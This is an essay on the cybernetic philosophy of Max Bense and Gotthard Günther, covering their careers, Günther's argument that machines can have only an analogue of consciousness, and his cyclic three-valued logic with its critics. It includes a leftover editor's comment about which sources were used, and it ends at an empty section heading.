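# Max Bense and Gotthard Günther on machine consciousness and trans-classical logic

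## How cybernetics brought Bense and Günther together

Max Bense (1910–1990) and Gotthard Günther (1900–1984) were German philosophers who took up cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They did so within a few years of 1948, when the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field. Both thought that the new calculating machines raised problems for philosophy as well as engineering. Bense, who taught in Stuttgart, came to the subject from mathematics, physics and the theory of art, while Günther, who lived in the United States, came to it from Hegel's philosophy. Between 1957 and 1980 each wrote about the other's work.

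### Two careers

Bense spent his first nine years in Strasbourg. He studied mathematics, physics, geology and philosophy in Bonn and took his doctorate there in 1937 with a thesis on quantum mechanics. The speeches in Universität Stuttgart's memorial volume *Zum Gedenken an Max Bense* (2000) outline his later career. Qualifying as a university teacher would have required six months at an Ordensburg, a Nazi Party training college. He refused and went to work as a physicist for IG Farben. In 1939 he meant to emigrate to America, but the war stopped him. After the war he administered the University of Jena and lectured there, then left the Soviet zone in 1948 without a post. He taught philosophy and the theory of science at the technical university in Stuttgart from 1949 until he retired in 1978.

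Bense was interested in machines from the start of his Stuttgart years. Leopold recounts in *On the relationships between philosophy of technology, cybernetics, and aesthetics* (2022) that he argued in *Technische Existenz* (1949) that people no longer live among landscapes and gardens but in a net of functions, relations and structures. Two years later he wrote an essay on Wiener's book, "Kybernetik oder die Metatechnik einer Maschine". Metatechnics (Metatechnik) was his name for what is philosophically new in the calculating machine, namely that engineers had begun to build functions, such as memory, that correspond to abilities of human consciousness. In the mid-1950s he ran the information department of the Ulm School of Design while developing an aesthetics based on information and signs. Walther, in *Max Bense's Informational and Semiotical Aesthetics*, describes the university gallery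 he directed from 1958 to 1978, which held about a hundred exhibitions, as a place where he could test this aesthetics.

Günther was a pastor's son from Silesia. According to Kronthaler's *anmerkungen zu . . . »Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen«* (2014), he studied philosophy, comparative religion, Indology and Sinology, received his doctorate in Berlin in 1933, and became assistant to the philosopher Arnold Gehlen in Leipzig in 1935. His wife, who was Jewish, had emigrated after the Nazi state barred her from her profession, and in 1937 he followed her to Italy. The couple went on to South Africa and reached the United States in 1940. There he worked at Harvard, became an American citizen in 1948 and got to know the science-fiction editor John W. Campbell. In 1952 he published American science fiction in German, including Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, with a Düsseldorf publisher who dropped the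 series after four volumes because it sold badly. That same year, a research grant suggested by the logician Kurt Gödel let him continue his work on logic.

That logic grew out of Günther's doctoral work on Hegel, in which he asked whether Hegel had described, in content though not in formulas, a kind of reason that classical logic does not cover. In a 1980 afterword, which an online journal reissued as *Nachwort zu "Beiträge ..." von Gotthard Günther* (2007), Bense observed that the bibliography of the 1933 Hegel book does not include Boole, Frege or Russell, and he suspected that Günther had left them out on purpose. If so, Günther already had a philosophical problem in mind when he turned to modern formal logic.

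Günther had no institutional position in cybernetics until he was over sixty. In 1960 he met Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and one of the field's founders. In 1961 he became a research professor at the University of Illinois's Biological Computer Laboratory, under its director Heinz von Foerster. Most of his recorded contacts with Bense and Stuttgart came before that appointment.

### The ideas they had in common

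A thermostat is the usual first example of cybernetics. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with a set value and switches the heating on or off. The changed temperature then becomes the next reading. This process, in which the result of an action returns as an input and corrects the next action, is called feedback. An automatic pilot works in the same way, and so does a hand reaching for a cup. Wiener proposed that one theory could cover all such systems, whether living or built.

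The loop in a thermostat carries very little energy. What it carries is information, and for this the American engineer Claude Shannon had supplied a measure in 1948. If a source sends messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

By Shannon's formula, a fair coin toss gives one bit of information and a choice among eight equally likely messages gives three, whatever the messages mean. Günther, in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (1957), counted Shannon's theory among the pillars of cybernetics. Wiener's remark that "Information is information, not matter or energy," which Kronthaler quotes, mattered more to philosophers than the formula did. If Wiener was right, information had no obvious place in a world divided into matter and mind. The remark does not by itself prove that information is a third kind of thing, since a materialist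 can reply that it is only a pattern in matter, as a melody is a pattern in sound.

In classical two-valued logic, every statement is either true or false, negation swaps the two values, and "A or not-A" is always true. Many-valued logics add further values. In the three-valued system of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a statement can have the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½. The value ½ suits statements about an undecided future, such as "there will be a sea battle tomorrow". The value of not-A is 1 minus the value of A, and "A or B" takes the higher of the two values. If A is ½, "A or not-A" is therefore also ½, so it is no longer always true.

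Two-valued logic has sixteen ways of joining two statements into a third, and three-valued logic has 19,683, but these counts do not determine what the third value means. Łukasiewicz placed his third value between true and false. Günther thought that such a logic remained classical in spirit, and he looked for a many-valued logic that would describe thinking about thinking as well as thinking about objects. He called this logic trans-classical, or non-Aristotelian. From about 1958, by Bense's dating, he interpreted it as a place-value logic (Stellenwertlogik), in which several two-valued logics each occupy a different place in one system.

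The German idealists, from Kant through Fichte and Schelling to Hegel, discussed "thinking about thinking" under the name of reflection. Someone who looks at a tree and thinks of it can then think about that thought, which makes the first thought the object of a second. She needs a third thought to make the second one an object. The idealists asked what a self must be if it can think about itself in this way but never fully grasp itself by doing so. Günther uses "reflection" to mean the process of thinking, whether it is directed towards objects or towards itself.

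Feedback resembles reflection, since in both a process takes its own result as its material. Günther made this connection in the preface to the enlarged 1963 edition of his book. He cited the English cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who had tied the potential depth of a reflecting system to its degree of self-reference, and remarked that this was exactly the direction logic had taken from Kant to Schelling. The resemblance is limited, because a thermostat receives a measurement back but does not form a thought about measuring. The central question of Günther's book was how far a machine could go from such feedback toward reflection.

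### Cybernetics in West Germany

Bense and Günther published in a country that was rapidly rebuilding its industry, but where many of the best-known intellectuals distrusted technology. The literary scholar Horst Thomé, in the Universität Stuttgart volume, describes a culture that set Goethe and the Christian West against science, the big city and economic materialism. Conservatives and left-wing thinkers shared this distrust. The Moscow philosopher Mikhailovsky (Михайловский, 2024), in *"Consciousness of machines" (1957, 1963) by Gotthard Günter*, lists Friedrich Georg Jünger, who saw machine technology as a danger to the richness of nature, alongside Adorno and Horkheimer on the left, who feared that mastery over nature would turn into mastery over the self.

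Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders offer the clearest contrast with Max Bense and Gotthard Günther. In a lecture published in 1954, Heidegger placed modern technology at the end of a long history of metaphysics, as the completion of Western philosophy. He later saw a doom in cybernetics. Anders, in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), wrote of a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can grasp of its consequences. His main example was the atomic bomb. Kronthaler contrasts Gotthard Günther with both critics. Heidegger thought that philosophy ended with technology, whereas Günther expected a new epoch of philosophy to begin with it. Anders thought human beings were obsolete, but Günther thought this only of the technology they had built so far.

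Bense also used the bomb as his point of comparison. In 1955 he wrote the foreword to *Denkmaschinen*, Elisabeth Walther's German translation of *Les machines à penser* by the French cyberneticist Louis Couffignal. He declared there that the decisive technical event of the age was the construction of the great mathematical machines, not the invention of the atomic bomb. Gunzenhäuser (1990), in *Max Bense*, credits him with having seen this before nearly all German philosophers of science and even many engineers, though this praise should be discounted a little because it comes from a former student writing in a Festschrift. Bense too complained that people were perfecting the technical world without being able to perfect themselves for it, which is close to Anders's gap. As a remedy he proposed a theory of technology and an education that would make people at home in it, rather than a retreat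 from it.

Kronthaler places Günther's 1957 book in a first great wave of enthusiasm for cybernetics, in both West and East. East German writers were still denouncing the field as a "reactionary pseudo-science" in 1954, but it had official standing soon afterwards. West German universities were slower, and opened their first degree courses in computer science only in the winter of 1969/70, in Karlsruhe and Munich. In 1963 Günther complained that the questions cyberneticists were asking abroad had not yet influenced logic in Germany as much as they should have.

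### The recorded contacts

The first known contact between Bense and Günther dates from 1955, when Günther published an essay in *Augenblick*, the literary journal Bense had founded. Bense also influenced what the journal published. Theo Lutz, who programmed the Stuttgart university's computer to produce random verse in 1959, recalls in the Universität Stuttgart volume that Bense walked in during the test run, asked Lutz whether he had gone mad, and immediately wanted an article for *Augenblick*.

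Also in 1955, Günther returned to Germany as a guest lecturer in Hamburg. The invitation came about through the sociologist Helmut Schelsky, his co-author on a 1937 book, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had been one of Bense's two rivals for the post in Stuttgart. In the winter semester of 1955/56, Günther gave a lecture at the University of Hamburg and then repeated it for the cybernetics working group of the technical university in Stuttgart. A slightly expanded version became part of his 1957 book. He wrote another part, on many-valued logic, in Chicago in the spring of 1956.

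Bense probably invited Günther to Stuttgart, though Günther's preface doesn't mention him in this connection and no other record settles the point. Bense was the university's philosopher and had directed its programme of general studies. Gunzenhäuser's list of the courses he took there as a student shows Bense teaching on cybernetics and "thinking machines" in 1955, and Leopold reports that Bense brought Wiener to lecture in Stuttgart and Ulm the same year. Bense is unlikely to have missed a visiting philosopher of cybernetics, but this doesn't show that he ran the working group or was present.

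The two men also shared a publisher, Agis in Baden-Baden, which published Bense's *Ästhetische Information* in 1956 and Günther's *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines") in 1957. In his book, Günther argued that a machine could have an analogue of consciousness but never the full inwardness of its maker. Günther reviewed Bense later in 1957, and Bense reviewed Günther in the monthly *Merkur* in 1960.

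In 1960 Günther also published a preliminary report on his generalised place-value logic in *Grundlagenstudien aus Kybernetik und Geisteswissenschaft*, a new journal for cybernetics and the humanities. Later accounts differ about who started the journal. Mikhailovsky writes that Günther and Bense founded it together. Helmar Frank, a doctoral student of Bense's who became one of the main figures in German cybernetics, recalled for the Universität Stuttgart volume that it was founded at Bense's suggestion, and did not mention Günther in this connection. Bense wrote only that people in Stuttgart had edited it at the time. Frank's account of the journal's origin is the safer one because he was close to the events, although he wrote almost forty years later. It leaves open whether Günther helped edit the journal.

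The last item is Bense's afterword to the third volume of Günther's collected essays, which Felix Meiner published in Hamburg in 1980. The exchange was slightly uneven. Bense wrote about Günther twice, while Günther wrote about Bense once. Günther also gained a lecture audience and two journals through Stuttgart when he held no German chair, and Bense received nothing comparable in return.

Publishers kept reissuing Günther's book for longer than its sales would suggest. Kronthaler reports 3,000 copies of a 107-page first edition in 1957, 2,000 copies of a 213-page second edition in 1963, and 1,075 copies of a 344-page third edition in 2002. The second edition added two appendices, one of them Günther's 1952 commentary on *I, Robot*, and a long third part on idealism and materialism, which he wrote under the impression that cybernetics was spreading fast in the Soviet Union. When he asked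 the publisher, Karl G. Fischer, how much space he could have, Fischer told him as much as he liked. Eberhard von Goldammer and Joachim Paul edited the third edition and added a late essay on cognition and volition. Kronthaler attributes that edition to their enthusiasm rather than to demand. Vittorio Klostermann published a fourth edition in 2021, which returns to the 1963 text.

No letters between Bense and Günther have come to light, so the account of their acquaintance rests on published texts. How well they knew each other, and what they discussed in Stuttgart if they met there, can only be inferred. Letters may survive among Bense's papers at the German Literature Archive in Marbach, which go back at least to *filosofische Aforismen 1* (1930), a handwritten manuscript from his student years.

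## Günther's argument about conscious machines

Günther held that engineers can keep transferring more of the mind to machines, with no fixed limit, but that no machine will ever be a self in the way its maker is. Kronthaler summarises the steps of this argument. Günther's *Homunkulus versus ROBOT* (2013), an online reissue of three essays from 1952, 1955 and 1957, shows how he thought such a machine would work.

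### A third domain beside object and subject

Günther began his argument with what machines could already do. In his 1952 commentary on *I, Robot*, he said the newest calculators had the mechanical preconditions for permanent and temporary memory, for learning and for recognising shapes. They could also choose between arithmetical routines. A machine built by Theodore Kalin and William Burkhart, no bigger than a television set, checked whether conclusions followed from a group of statements. Günther reported that even conservative cyberneticists thought machines could in theory repeat every function of consciousness except creative activity.

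People had counted memory and inference as workings of the mind or spirit (Geist). But Günther argued that if an engineer can build a function into a machine, that function was never spirit. In Kronthaler's wording, whatever can be made into an object and split off into a machine cannot be the inner, individual nature of a human being. Such a function is not matter either, if Wiener was right that information is neither matter nor energy. Günther concluded that there must be a third domain beside object and subject, which he called information or the process of reflection.

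Günther took the third domain entirely from what philosophers had called the subject, which he divided into a part that engineers can reproduce and an inwardness that they cannot. He left the object as it was, and two-valued logic still holds for statements about objects such as stones.

He called that inwardness introscendence (Introszendenz). The word parallels "transcendence" because the self lies beyond thought on the inside, just as a thing in the world lies beyond it on the outside. Günther supported the idea with an argument from the English cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that any act of interpretation presupposes a self that interprets. For example, a woman might learn that her recognition of faces, which felt like an inner act, is a mechanism. She would then correct her view of that ability, but there would still have to be a self that held the old view and gave it up.

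From these premises Günther concluded that a mechanical brain can never wholly take on the character of an I, and that reflection can never wholly become an object, though both processes can continue indefinitely. Similarly, each term in the series ½, ¾, ⅞, … is closer to 1 than the one before, but none reaches it. One can calculate the remaining distance at every step of the series, but Günther offered no measure of the distance between a machine and a self. His claim that this distance never disappears therefore depends entirely on the premise about inwardness.

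### The thing, the I and the Thou

Classical logic writes the identity of anything with itself as A = A, whether A is a stone or a person. Günther thought this hid a difference that everyone knows from experience. He worked with three components: object, process of reflection and subject. These form three pairs, and each pair gave him a kind of identity that leaves out the third component.

| Identity | What it joins | What it leaves out | What it describes |
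|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of being | Object and process | Subject | A thing |
| Identity of reflection | Process and subject | Object | The I |
| Transcendental identity | Object and subject | Process | The Thou |

The last row is the unusual one. I meet another person as a body in the world, and I credit that body with an inner life like mine. But I never experience her thinking as it happens, because I can experience only my own that way. A philosophy with only two components cannot express this difference, since both of us fall under "subject". It therefore suggests that I can learn what other people are by looking deeply enough into myself. Kronthaler repeats Günther's jibe that utopians have always worked this way, looking in their own hearts for the rules by which everyone else should live.

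Günther saw machines as a remedy for people's inability to share their inner lives. Two people can still work together to build a model of subjectivity outside themselves, and the model will be equally open and equally foreign to both. He expected this to help because of a principle he traced from Hobbes and Vico to American pragmatism, that human beings understand only what they make. In 1952 he wrote that we could always walk, but we understood how we walk only once we fully understood joints and levers. He concluded that to understand consciousness, we must treat it as an activity and repeat it in the outside world. He thought introspection was useless for this.

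This is the most attractive part of the theory, and one can accept it without the rest. Two people who disagree about what remembering is can at least test the same machine. But on Günther's own terms, the model contains only what is public in both of them. It can show one person how the other's memory may work and how far their memories are alike, but it brings neither any closer to the other's inwardness.

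### Why a classical machine cannot think

Günther distinguished two kinds of machine. The older kind, which he called classical or Archimedean, descends from the lever. It is modelled on the human arm and does work by moving its parts. In a car engine, for example, the piston, connecting rod and crankshaft repeat the movement of an arm at work. The "second" machine would be modelled on the brain and deliver information instead of work.

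A driver in city traffic shows what the first kind lacks. The light is green, which means go under the rules, but the junction is still full of cars, so the driver brakes. The driver produced the information for that decision from the situation rather than taking it from a rule, and Günther held that doing so requires consciousness. The calculators of 1952 did not qualify, because they only transformed information that someone had given them. Transistors and transformers no longer worked like levers, since nothing in them moves except particles and fields, but they did not qualify either, because they delivered no information.

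In "Seele und Maschine", which Bense's journal *Augenblick* published in 1955, Günther described the same deficiency in terms of order. A classical machine regulates the relations among its own parts, but someone else must regulate its relation to the world. A Rolls-Royce on the bed of the Rhine may be in perfect condition, but it is still out of place. American designers had recently gone slightly further with a convertible that used a moisture-sensitive cell to raise its roof and close its windows if it rained while the car was parked. To a naive observer, the car seemed to act of its own accord.

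Günther used a calculation from Ashby to answer the obvious objection that the car does the same thing every time. A component with two settings gives a machine two patterns of behaviour, so n such components give it 2ⁿ. A person who changed her pattern of behaviour ten times a second, day and night, for seventy years, without ever repeating one, would need about 22 billion patterns, because seventy years contain about 2.2 billion seconds. Thirty-five components are enough, since they give about 34 billion patterns, while thirty-four give about 17 billion. Leibniz had thought that an organism differs from a machine by being infinitely complicated, but Günther concluded that predictable and unpredictable spontaneity differ only in degree.

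The calculation is correct, but it proves less than Günther wanted. A 35-digit binary counter running at ten steps a second would also go seventy years without repeating itself, yet it is completely predictable. A person's behaviour impresses us because it is both new and suited to the situation, and the calculation doesn't show that a machine's behaviour would suit the situation.

Günther had a better example in John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine. The machine carries a "tail", a full description of how it is built. It builds a new machine from the description, then copies the tail and attaches the copy to the new machine. If the tail leaves some choices to chance, each generation can differ from the last. After enough generations, people would face machines they had not built or, strictly speaking, designed, and no longer fully understood. That removes one traditional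 reason for separating soul from machine, namely that we know how the machine works because we made it.

### What the second machine would need

Günther argued that installing every function of consciousness in one device would not make it conscious, because two things would still be missing. He illustrated this with an image from Plato's *Theaetetus*, the Trojan horse, which was full of Greek heroes with all their faculties but was not itself conscious.

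The functions must first work as a unity. In 1952 there were machines for logic and machines for arithmetic, but a person had to operate both. Günther wanted the logic machine to take that person's place and work with the arithmetic machine directly. The coupled system then needs to be steered from above, by a feedback loop in which

- the coupled machines produce information and pass it to a controller,
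- the controller, which follows a different and richer logic, changes what the information means, much as coloured glasses change the look of a landscape, and
- the changed information returns to the coupled machines and directs what they do next.

Günther held that information that comes back to itself altered in this way is consciousness. He defended this step by saying that nobody had ever been able to imagine consciousness as anything else. This defence is weak, because many industrial controllers have a second controller that adjusts their settings in the light of their results, and few people would call the pair conscious. The argument therefore depends on what the richer logic adds, and in 1952 Günther could only point to fragments of many-valued systems.

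### Robot and homunculus

The 1957 book has an appendix on the homunculus, the little man whom alchemists hoped to grow in a flask. Günther thought the homunculus and the robot rested on opposite ideas of nature, even though the homunculus looks like an early version of the robot.

The alchemist starts from inorganic matter and hopes to take it through every stage that led to human beings, but faster and in a smaller space. He supplies the formula and then must leave the work to nature. Günther gave two reasons why this must fail. The process cannot be shortened without leaving out something essential, and it cannot start at the true beginning, which is not a physical state. Even if the alchemist succeeded, he would learn nothing about consciousness, because he would have had no part in producing it.

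The builder of a robot brain works with two materials, matter and information. He takes the laws of matter as they are and imposes the laws of his own thinking on them. The result is his own work, so he can recognise himself in it and learn from it.

To justify the second material, Günther asserted that the world contained all its information from the start and that the total, like that of energy, never changes. He gave no argument for this, and it does not follow from the theory of information that cybernetics used. Shannon's measure of information, H, is not conserved, since it rises whenever a source gains another equally likely message. The contrast between robot and homunculus does not depend on Günther's claim, because it requires only the difference between designing a process and waiting for one.

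### Consciousness without a self

In 1952 Günther argued that the second machine might have simple consciousness but could not have self-consciousness. He pointed out that the first occurs without the second in ordinary life. Someone waking from chloroform is aware of things before she is aware of herself as the one perceiving them. Newborn children, and probably animals, have experiences without the thought "I". Günther saw no theoretical reason why a mechanism could not reach that level. Such a machine would be only dimly aware, like an infant, even though it could do differential calculus.

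Günther's case against self-conscious robots came from logic. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski had shown that one can define truth for a sufficiently rich formal language only in a stronger language, called a metalanguage. Günther reasoned that a designer must likewise describe a robot's thinking in a language stronger than the robot's own. He held that a language with words such as "I" and "self" is already of the highest order. A designer could not give a robot that language, because there would be no stronger one in which to describe the robot's thinking.

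This argument fails because building a device that uses a language is a different task from defining truth for that language. An engineer can specify circuits without a theory of what every sentence they produce will mean. Günther's own example from 1955 shows the problem, since the later generations of von Neumann's machine have no designer whose language could prove inadequate. He added that a creator and creature who spoke the same language would be intellectual equals, which he called absurd, but that assumes what he had set out to prove.

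A robot with no I of its own raises the question of whose experiences it has. Günther replied that the robot's I lies in its maker. In his account, the human soul lies within the person, out of reach, while an animal's lies in its environment and a robot's in the mind of its engineer. He answered the objection that this would be somebody else's I by saying that all selves are identical at the deepest level, and joked that "mine" and "yours" are distinctions better suited to toothbrushes. This is hard to reconcile with the 1957 book, where much of the argument depends on the difference between I and Thou.

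By 1955 Günther was putting the question more carefully. He wrote that asking whether a machine "has" consciousness is senseless until we say what "has" means, since a person has thoughts in a different sense than grass has a green colour. He proposed asking instead whether a machine could respond so intelligently that we would feel compelled to interpret its behaviour as conscious. The second part of *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* explores this possibility through a machine that responds to meanings as well as to causes. Günther allowed that we might have to call it conscious, but only as an analogue of consciousness (Bewußtseinsanalogie), a constructed likeness of lower rank than its original.

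### Two doubtful premises

Günther's rule that whatever can be built is not spirit means that no machine could refute his thesis. If engineers built a machine that wrote good poems, kept promises and worried about its future, the rule would imply that poetry, promises and worry had never belonged to the inner self. Günther welcomed this consequence, writing that the self casts off its old forms into the machine and withdraws to a deeper layer, growing richer each time. Claude Shannon had said of his chess-playing design that one must either admit that the machine thinks or redefine thinking, and following Günther's rule always means redefining it.

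Kronthaler defends the practice with the example of arithmetic. Computers calculate far faster than people, and he thinks this should have taught us to stop treating calculation as a mark of humanity. Instead, he argues, we made the computer a metaphor for all thought. He may well be right about calculation. But a long run of abilities passing to machines is equally good evidence that nothing uniquely human will be left, and the rule doesn't help us decide between the two readings. It works as a definition of "spirit", but we can't use it to predict what machines will be unable to do.

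The argument from Ashby has a different fault. Even if I am more certain that I am conscious than of anything else, I cannot infer from this what produces my consciousness. People were certain that they had toothache long before anyone knew about nerves. A conscious mechanism, if there were one, would be entitled to the same certainty.

Günther came close to conceding this in 1952. He wrote that when we say the self has no floor, we can strictly mean only that our consciousness never reaches one. The floor might lie just beyond the point we have reached and retreat a step whenever we advance. Our minds would then be finite, but we could never find that out from within. If so, an inwardness that no reflection can exhaust is compatible with a finite mechanism, and introscendence limits what we can know about ourselves but not what engineers can build.

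In the preface to the 1963 edition, Günther loosened the limit further. He called it meaningless to ask whether human beings would still be superior to a machine with fully reflexive consciousness. He seems to have lost interest in the ranking. Saying that a machine might differ from us in kind without ranking below us does not easily reconcile the preface with the 1957 book, because an analogue of consciousness was by definition of lower rank, and if the old limit held, no fully reflexive machine could exist to be compared with anyone.

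### Critics and heirs

The philosopher Hans Lenk criticised the book in 1971. Günther's defenders have tended to excuse its wording. Kronthaler blames the title, which he thinks still raises false expectations in most readers. An editorial note in the 2013 reissue calls the term "three-valued logic" somewhat misleading and explains that the text reflects what Günther knew in 1957, before his work expanded rapidly in Illinois. Both points are fair, but neither supports the two premises, which do not depend on the title or on the number of logical values.

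In *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen – die Mechanik des Bewusstseins* (2023), the sociologists Werner Vogd and Jonathan Harth apply Günther's ideas to current artificial intelligence. They used large language models such as GPT-4 as co-authors or as colleagues to test ideas on. They write that machines with a subjective perspective look less and less like science fiction and more like something that will soon exist, if it doesn't already.

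One of their reasons is that sufficiently complex cybernetic systems develop peculiarities that nobody can foresee or calculate from outside. How an artificial intelligence reaches its results is usually as hard to understand as the behaviour of a child who has been asked to tidy its room, so it is natural to credit both with something like subjectivity. They also describe every computer as an interpreter, because it picks some features out of the data and ignores the rest, and a different program would have picked others. Even a program with no freedom of choice therefore gives one of many possible readings of the world.

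Neither reason is strong, since the weather is also hard to predict and a kitchen scale that rounds to the nearest gram also discards detail. Vogd and Harth do show that the question Günther asked in 1955, whether we would feel compelled to treat a machine as conscious, has become a practical one. Their account also challenges his idea that the robot's "I" lies in its maker. That idea suited a machine whose designer had planned every circuit, but it is much harder to apply to a system whose makers cannot reconstruct how it reached its answer.

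<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: I left out S1, the vordenker.de copy of Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen. The researcher's note says the tool barred a scan of this book and said not to look for it under another address, and S1 is the same book. The section rests on S2 (separately reissued essays, two of which are also appendices to the book) and S4. The Ashby argument about the self, Part II's machine that responds to meanings, the 1963 preface and the fact of Lenk's 1971 criticism are stated only as your brief gives them; Lenk's own arguments are missing. If S1 is cleared for use, these points and Part II's account of causality can be filled in. The short name supplied for S3 was "Günther"; I named its authors, Vogd and Harth, whose foreword and introduction are the only parts used. -->

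## Günther's three-valued logic and Bense's account of it

In the second part of *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, Günther set out a first version of the richer logic he thought a conscious machine would need. He used only small tables so that readers with no training in logic could follow him.

### Why reflection needs a third value

Günther treated negation as the logical counterpart of reflection. For him, a statement about a tree stands for the object, and its negation stands for the thinking that sets itself apart from the object. In *Gotthard Günther*, a review of Günther's *Idee und Grundriß einer nicht-Aristotelischen Logik* ("Idea and Outline of a Non-Aristotelian Logic", 1959), the Bonn philosopher Oskar Becker (1963) explained why two values are then too few. Negating a statement twice returns us to the original statement, so thinking about thinking would return us to the tree,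 whereas Hegel held that it leads to something new.

Günther therefore used three values:

- I, irreflexive being, stands for whatever simply exists, such as a stone.
- R, simple reflection, stands for thought about such an object.
- D, double reflection, stands for reflection on the opposition between I and R, which is how a subject knows itself.

In two-valued logic R and D coincide, and I and R serve as "true" and "false". Günther gave values to things as well as to statements because, he argued, thoughts about stones can be false but stones themselves cannot. He concluded that a thing is one-valued and a mind two-valued, and he asked whether a mind could have three values.

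### Three logics in one table

In ordinary logic, "p and q" is false if either part is false, and "p or q" is true if either part is true. Günther wrote out the same two functions for each pair of his three values.

| Pair | "And" picks | "Or" picks |
|---|---|---|
| I/R | R | I |
| R/D | D | R |
| I/D | D | I |

We combine the three logics into one by choosing "and" or "or" separately for each pair of values. If p and q have the same value, the result has that value. Günther's function p Δ q uses "and" for I/R and R/D, but "or" for I/D.

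| p | q | p Δ q |
|---|---|---|
| I | I | I |
| I | R | R |
| I | D | I |
| R | I | R |
| R | R | R |
| R | D | D |
| D | I | I |
| D | R | D |
| D | D | D |

R wins against I, D wins against R, and I wins against D, so the preference runs in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Günther's companion function, p ∇ q, gives the other value for every pair, so its circle runs the other way.

One consequence is that brackets matter:

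(I Δ R) Δ D = R Δ D = D

I Δ (R Δ D) = I Δ D = I

With Δ, moving the brackets changes the result exactly when all three values occur. Bracket placement never matters in a chain of only classical "and"s or only "or"s, which is why we can write "p and q and r" without brackets.

Two choices for each of three pairs give eight functions in all.

| I/R | R/D | I/D | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | D | D | D, then R, then I |
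| R | D | I | circle (Δ) |
| R | R | D | R, then D, then I |
| R | R | I | R, then I, then D |
| I | D | D | D, then I, then R |
| I | D | I | I, then D, then R |
| I | R | D | circle (∇) |
| I | R | I | I, then R, then D |

Six of the eight follow a ranking, and for those six the brackets make no difference.

Günther built his interpretation on the other two. He thought that classical logic always ranks being above thought, since thought depends on an object and can get it wrong. In Δ and ∇, no value ranks highest. He took this to be the formal core of what Hegel called absolute mediation, in which thought is no longer subordinate to its object, and noted that Hegel had also spoken of a circle.

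The contrast with classical logic is weaker than it looks. A preference can be circular only if there are at least three options, so we cannot conclude anything about being and thought from the absence of circular preferences in two-valued logic. Also, when one input is true and the other false, "and" selects false and "or" selects true, and neither preference is more classical than the other.

### The difference from Łukasiewicz

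Łukasiewicz's third value lies between true and false, but Kronthaler describes Günther's extra values as lying outside that pair, where they build more complex structures instead of dividing the interval from 0 to 1 more finely. In *Die Theorie der "mehrwertigen" Logik*, Günther complained that the first many-valued logicians had ignored the problem of objectivity. He thought that they had looked only at the subjective side of logic, and that probability is not a category of objective reality.

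Formally, the two systems are closer than this suggests. If I is 1, R is ½ and D is 0, the function that uses "and" for all three pairs is Łukasiewicz's "and", which takes the lower value, and the function that uses "or" for all three pairs is his "or". Δ is neither function, whatever numbers are assigned, because it orders the three values in a circle rather than from lowest to highest.

But we can still define Δ in Łukasiewicz's system. His "if A then B" has the value 1 unless B is lower than A, in which case its value is 1 minus the difference. So "not (if A then not-A)" has the value 1 when A is 1, and 0 otherwise, which makes it a test for the value 1. There are similar tests for ½ and 0. With these we can write out Δ row by row, because Δ gives R only where R is already one of the inputs. Günther's cyclic function was therefore already available in the older system, and his contribution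 was to single it out and interpret it.

### Levels of reflection

Günther read the three values as levels. He argued that the logic of I/D spans the other two logics because its values are not adjacent and are connected only by R. He concluded that this logic must represent a reflection on the two narrower ones, and that three-valued functions show differences of reflection within consciousness instead of truth and falsehood.

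The table for Δ does not support this. If we replace I by R, R by D and D by I throughout, the row in which I and R give R becomes the row in which R and D give D, which is already in the table. Every other row also becomes an existing row, so the table stays the same. Nothing in the table identifies I with being or D with the highest level. R lies between I and D only because Günther listed the values in that order, and in a circle of three each value is next to both of the others.

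Günther then moved from logic to machines. If each two-valued logic describes a standpoint from which someone can experience being, there must be three standpoints. We know two of them, our own and that of other people. According to Günther, animists believed the third had always been in things, while the German idealists placed it at the end of history, in an absolute mind. He thought it was a remainder that thinking cannot dissolve, and that people can deal with it only by acting, that is, by projecting it into the outside world as technology.

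This is a striking account of why people might want to build thinking machines, but the logic doesn't establish it. Three values form three pairs as a matter of arithmetic, and four values form six, which by the same reasoning would give six standpoints. Günther needed a separate argument that each pair corresponds to a possible subject, and the one he had was the division into object, process and subject that opens his book.

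### Schmitz's objection

In *Gotthard Günther*, a long review of *Idee und Grundriß*, the Kiel philosopher Hermann Schmitz (1961) attacked Günther's notion of a value. In logic, a truth value is a property of a statement that fixes its relation to the truth. Schmitz complained that Günther never defined the word in any other way, yet used it for the names of colours, for being and thought, and for the process of reflection. He also objected that Günther joined nouns with signs that only make sense between statements. For example, "if there is a subject, there is also an object" means something, but "if subject, then object" does not.

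The complaint also applies to the 1957 tables. Günther explained I, R and D there as being and kinds of reflection, but the letters p and q normally stand for statements, and it is hard to say what it would mean for "the rose is red" to have the value D.

Schmitz found another confusion in Günther's treatment of "if … then". In classical logic, a false statement implies every statement. Günther turned this into the claim that the negative implies both itself and the positive, while the positive implies only itself, and he took this as more evidence that being ranks above thought. But the false is not the same as the negative. If not-p always implied p, then assuming not-p would lead to a contradiction, and so we could prove any statement p.

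Schmitz welcomed the attention to the gulf between I and Thou, but he found no compelling reason in the book to connect this concrete problem with the number of truth values. He also thought it odd to blame Aristotle for two-valued logic, since Łukasiewicz had taken his third value from Aristotle's discussion of the future.

Schmitz thought the question of reforming logic deserved to be taken seriously, and he sketched a case for reform himself. Some things may be so indeterminate that nothing, even in the things themselves, settles whether they are identical or different. A three-valued logic could describe them without contradiction, but so could a two-valued logic if we stopped defining "different" as "not identical". Schmitz preferred the two-valued option because it changes less.

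Günther replied briefly in the preface to the 1963 edition of *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*. He cited a 1962 paper by the British cyberneticist D. M. MacKay, who had given a precise technical correlate for the distinction between I and Thou. Günther argued that if the distinction has a technical correlate, it must also matter to formal logic. He added that people unversed in cybernetic logic still disputed this, and named Schmitz's review in a footnote.

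This doesn't answer Schmitz, because a technical difference between I and Thou would not by itself require a third value. Engineers describe machines with many kinds of component in ordinary two-valued logic. Günther also didn't say there what a value is. He wrote a longer reply by hand but didn't publish it.

### Place values, transjunctions and kenograms

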